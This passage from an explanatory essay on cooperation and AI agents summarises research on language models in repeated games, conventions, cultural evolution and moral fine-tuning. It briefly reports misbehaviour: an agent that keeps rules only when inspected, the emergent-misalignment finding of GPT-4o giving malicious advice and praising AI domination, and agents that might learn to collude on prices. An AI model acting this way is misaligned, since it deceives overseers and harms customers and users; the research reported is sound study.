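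Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards for winning are high, Stafford and Trager find that the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This is in tension with Anthropic's policy of February 2026, under which a large lead makes restraint more likely. In the model, the leader shares knowledge because it needs the laggard's consent, and a large lead removes that need. Anthropic's policy makes sense for a leader that would hold back by choice, a kind of actor the model leaves out.

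Constructivists ask where the idea of a race came from. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to produce one. The description affects budgets, military plans and industrial policy, and the other government sees those preparations and makes its own. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, scholars and others who also question whether the description is right.

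The thesis distinguishes races for resources such as chips and computing power, races for usable weapons, and contests that governments consider necessary for survival. It associates races for resources most closely with war and finds that the last kind can give rivals a reason to cooperate. It therefore does not claim that alarming language always makes things worse. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives one such reason, since the size of the danger makes restraint attractive. The thesis classes the present competition as mainly a race for resources.

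A rationalist can accept that the phrase "arms race" has effects, because a speech about winning the race can push a government's trust in its rival below the threshold for cooperation. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, similarly argues that leaders' beliefs about AI can lead them to attack even if those beliefs are false. These effects all work through beliefs. The stronger constructivist claim is that preferences change too, so that officials who spend years describing China or the United States as the opponent in a race come to value beating it for its own sake. That would make them the negative altruists that Gowa described.

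Reliable inspections would help show which of the two claims is right. If the phrase has only made governments distrust each other, each should slow down once it can see that the other has slowed down. If it has changed what they want, some would keep racing after their rival had visibly stopped, even if they gained nothing else and accepted the risk to themselves.

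## What repeated interaction changes in AI agents

The companies in this race also build AI agents, which are programs that act for someone over many steps. Many run on language models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they increasingly interact with one another. Researchers can save an agent after twenty seasons, run ten copies from the same moment, or delete all its memory and start again. They couldn't do any of this with Marit.

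### Reward, parameters and instructions

Suppose Marit lets an AI agent decide how much her boat catches. At least three things could count as the agent's interests.

The first is its reward, the score that developers use in training to make successful behaviour more likely. An agent rewarded for profit may not want profit, because it may have learned something else that scored equally well. If Jon inspected every catch during training, an agent that always keeps to the limit and one that keeps to it only under inspection would have earned the same reward. Similarly, in Güth and Yaari's evolutionary approach, earnings shape what people want, but people may want something other than earnings.

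The second is the dispositions stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These numbers determine how the model tends to respond to any text, including text about situations that are new to it.

The third is the goals in the agent's current instructions and memory. The memory is the record of past seasons that the software shows the model before each decision. Marit can replace "maximise profit" with "look after Jon" in a few seconds, and the same model may then pursue a different aim.

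An agent's dispositions come closest to interests in the sense used so far. A goal in its instructions is more like an order to an employee, and the agent pursues it because training has disposed it to follow instructions. But not every disposition is an interest, since a tendency to open with a friendly move may be only a habit. An interest would guide the agent's choices in many situations, as a ranking of outcomes does.

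### Clearing the memory and playing again

Using a model does not normally change its parameters. Twenty seasons with Jon's agent can therefore have a lasting effect only if a record of them stays in memory or developers use the record to train the model again.

A researcher can test whether repeated play changed an agent's memory or the model itself by clearing the memory. After two agents have played repeatedly, she deletes everything one of them has stored since the first round, restores its original instructions and has it play again. If it plays as it did at the start, the change was in its memory. If it still plays as it did in the later rounds, either someone retrained the model or she missed a copy of the record. Models choose partly at random, so she needs many runs before and after the reset.

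If she knows that the parameters are fixed, she knows the result in advance. The test is more useful for a commercial agent whose maker may train it on past conversations. She can also do the reverse and give the veteran's memory to a fresh copy. The copy will then behave like the veteran, whereas a stranger who read Marit's logbook would not become fond of Jon.

The test shows where a change is stored, but not what kind of change it is. A note that Jon has kept the limit twenty times supports an expectation that he will keep it again, while a note that Jon's livelihood matters may work as a new goal. The earlier tests, which used a known last round and a secret choice, can help separate the two. The researcher can run many copies of the agent from the same saved memory and tell half that this season is the last. Apart from chance, any difference between the two halves comes from telling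 them this.

### Retaliation in ten-round games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play ten-round games, with the full history of play in each model's prompt. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and the other player 0. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

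This looks like grim trigger, but it was also the most profitable response, because defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 10 a round instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, as a self-interested player would. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. The model's parameters and payoffs were the same in each case. The new information probably changed what GPT-4 expected of its partner, though it may also have worked as a hint to forgive.

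However, GPT-4 did not behave like an egoist who plans ahead. It played the last round the same way as earlier rounds, and it did not respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue.

Another game showed that a model can correctly predict its partner's move and not act on the prediction. Both players earned more if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two. By the fifth round GPT-4 could predict the partner's next move, yet it kept choosing its favourite. When the researchers asked it to predict the move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too. Someone who saw only its earlier choices might have concluded that GPT-4 had not noticed the pattern.

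Results also vary between models and prompts. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's Llama models cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than people do. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that one sentence praising defection in the instructions would probably bias a model's play heavily. These are older models, and newer ones may play differently.

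### How a convention forms among agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied agreement in groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. The agents were instructed to maximise their own points, with no mention of a group, and each remembered only its last five interactions. Groups built on three of the four models agreed on a single letter within about fifteen rounds, and groups built on the fourth took longer.

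Expectations are enough to explain this. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. An agent that wants only points has good reason to use the letter that others use. Unlike Marit, who is tempted to exceed the catch limit, the agent has no incentive to break the convention, so the experiment cannot show whether it would keep to a norm against its own interest.

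If Ashery and colleagues had cleared the memory of an agent whose group had settled on M, their figures suggest that it would have gone back to choosing almost evenly. But if the whole group had started again, it would probably have settled on M again. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. The parameters favoured M from the start, but this showed only after a mixed history. A researcher who clears an agent's memory and looks only at its first move could miss a disposition like this.

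The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In one case, the group abandoned its convention without any such agents. An agent that remembers only five interactions has no record of how long its group has followed a convention, so it has no basis for the attachment to old norms that Wendt expected.

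### Advice passed from one generation to the next

A written strategy can outlast the agent that wrote it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave twelve agents 10 units each and paired them at random for twelve rounds. In each pair, one agent could give part of its wealth to the other, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but the giver could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. After the twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

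Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents gave more over the generations, as their rising average wealth shows. Groups of GPT-4o agents gave less, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its wealth on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 40 per cent, while one in the tenth planned to start with 62 per cent and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy agents.

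The Claude agents' strategies changed because successful strategies survived and newcomers revised them. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own wealth, and the parameters never changed, so the donations alone don't show that the agents had come to care about one another. If the researchers had deleted the inherited advice, the eleventh generation would have begun much like the first.

The three models may have differed because of dispositions they already had from training. In the most successful Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the agents whose advice they had read, while in the most successful GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal and suggest testing new agents against a fixed population.

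### Training one selfish agent and one moral agent

Developers can change a model's dispositions directly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with two copies of GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Each copy received 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. The answers in one set maximised the player's own payoff, while those in the other maximised the homo moralis formula with a κ of 0.5, which gives equal weight to self-interest and to what would happen if everyone did the same.

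The researchers then tested both copies in three kinds of game, starting a new conversation each time. The copies had no memory of earlier conversations, so any lasting difference had to be in their parameters. The table compares the copies with the original GPT-4o and with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Selfish training | Moral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
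| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: answers cooperation with cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: returns part of the money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The second row shows the clearest success. The selfish agent never returned a favour, while the moral agent usually did. But the moral agent returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in a version where its formula recommends defecting second. In that version, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a player who exploited a cooperative first mover got 90 and left the other with 10. Each player was equally likely to move first, so if everyone cooperated first and defected second, they would average 50.

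The new dispositions carried over to other games less well. A selfish player in the trust game should keep all the money, but the selfish agent returned some of it more than half the time. Under both formulas, accepting any offer in the ultimatum game is also the better choice, because accepting earns more than refusing. But at the least generous split, where accepting earned 15 points and refusing earned 10, the selfish agent always refused and the moral agent nearly always did.

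The selfish agent made mistakes even in the game it had trained on. It always cooperated when moving first, even though, in the version just described, its own stated beliefs about the other player implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

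They also had pairs of agents set prices as rival sellers over 300 rounds. Sellers who competed fully would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Two moral agents charged less than two selfish ones when the instructions emphasised long-run profit, and often went slightly below 1.47 when the instructions encouraged competition. Lower prices would be good for customers, but the formula favours higher ones, because it values each price by what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same. The training may have strengthened a broader idea of good behaviour, in which customers matter too.

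Lu and colleagues also tried describing the selfish and moral outlooks in the instructions, without extra training. Both versions of GPT-4o then cooperated often, and the payoffs had little effect on their choices. The researchers acknowledge that more detailed instructions might have worked better, but those instructions would have had to spell out what to do in each kind of game.

### Changing the reward

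Lu and colleagues' agents learned from correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the other player scored 0.

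One moral reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Under this reward, if the partner cooperates, an agent gets 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore always better, as it would be for someone with an α of 1. Another reward penalised an agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

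A model that had learned a selfish strategy unlearned it when the researchers replaced its reward with a moral one, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these results hardly prove a general change because the training and test games were so similar. It also describes the earlier work by Lu and colleagues as limited to games. The later tests with prices and safety questions partly answer that objection, although the agents' behaviour in those tests did not always match their formulas.

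In these experiments, the researchers chose the new reward, and it led to cooperation. Wendt claims the reverse, that cooperation leads to new interests. To test this claim on a learning agent, suppose its reward is always its own payoff and it takes later rounds into account. Against tit for tat in Tennant and colleagues' game, it can earn 3 a round by cooperating and will do worse by defecting repeatedly, so it can learn to cooperate. If it then meets a partner who always cooperates, it can earn 4 a round by defecting, and with enough further training it will learn to do that. It may keep cooperating for a while first, like the people at Kellogg after their games became shorter. But since its reward hasn't changed, this continued cooperation is only a habit that fades with training.

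If an agent's reward were its own payoff plus α times its partner's, an α above 1/3 would lead it to learn to cooperate even with a partner who could not retaliate. But something outside the agent's ordinary learning has to raise α. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues used selection to do this in simulated populations. Each agent learned from a reward during its lifetime, and selection altered part of that reward between generations. Agents developed cooperative motives under some forms of selection, such as selection for rewards that made a whole group successful. Caring owners in the harbour also needed favourable conditions to spread.

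This kind of selection changes the rewards found in a population without making any agent value a particular partner. A programmer could make an agent do so by using the Amsterdam economists' rule, so that each generous act by a partner raised α. Cooperation would then change the agent's reward, but only because the programmer designed it to.

### Small lessons with wide effects

If developers retrain agents on records of their interactions, the training may also change how the agents behave in very different situations. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 400 prisoner's dilemma examples. Afterwards, it better resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, showed less social bias and refused fewer harmless requests. Its answers to short factual questions were about as accurate as before. None of the training examples concerned these subjects.

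Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised AI domination of humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Training on similar examples in which users asked for insecure code for a class did not have this effect. The difference apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

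These results make it plausible that training on records of cooperation could give an agent a general disposition to cooperate, though neither experiment tested this. That disposition might be unwelcome, because two sellers' agents that keep prices high are also cooperating with each other. A company that trained its agents on its most profitable negotiations could teach them to collude in other settings too.

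### Whether an AI agent can have interests at all

One could object that an "interest" is only a convenient description of what an AI agent does, as when we say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. On this view, saying that an agent has come to care about its partner adds nothing to the observation that it now gives more. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to GPT-4o's choices and found a strong apparent dislike of earning more than its partner, but they warn that such figures summarise behaviour and have no direct psychological meaning.

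But economists cannot observe what people want either. They attribute a ranking of outcomes to someone when it predicts her choices both in the situations they used to estimate it and in new ones. By the same standard, the word "interest" can be useful for an AI agent if one ranking predicts what it does with new partners, in new games and under new wording. The agent does not have to behave the same way everywhere, since even an egoist with fixed interests behaves differently in the last round.

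Many models do not clearly meet this standard. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in repeated games, with neutral wording and then with stories that made one choice the ethical one. In one story, the agent ran an AI company that could win customers from a rival by training on their private data. GPT-4o cooperated 20 per cent of the time with neutral wording and 68 per cent with the stories. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, also neutrally worded, it cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first.

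Some of this variation is compatible with stable interests. In Backmann and colleagues' study, half the opponents always defected, which gives even an agent that cares about others a reason to stop cooperating. The stories also added customers and others who could be harmed, so a model that cared about them would have had a new reason to cooperate. Rewording a game without changing who could be harmed is a cleaner test of whether interests are stable. When Akata and colleagues relabelled the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two versions, both of which used coins.

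Alibaba's Qwen-3 came closest to being a consistent egoist. It never cooperated under neutral wording and cooperated only 8 per cent of the time in the stories. Lu and colleagues' moral agent is harder to classify, because its choices across the three games fitted a κ of about 0.41, close to the 0.5 used in its training, but its low prices and rejected offers did not fit the formula.

People are not fully consistent either. Mousa's footballers behaved differently on and off the pitch, but few would conclude from this that they had no interests.
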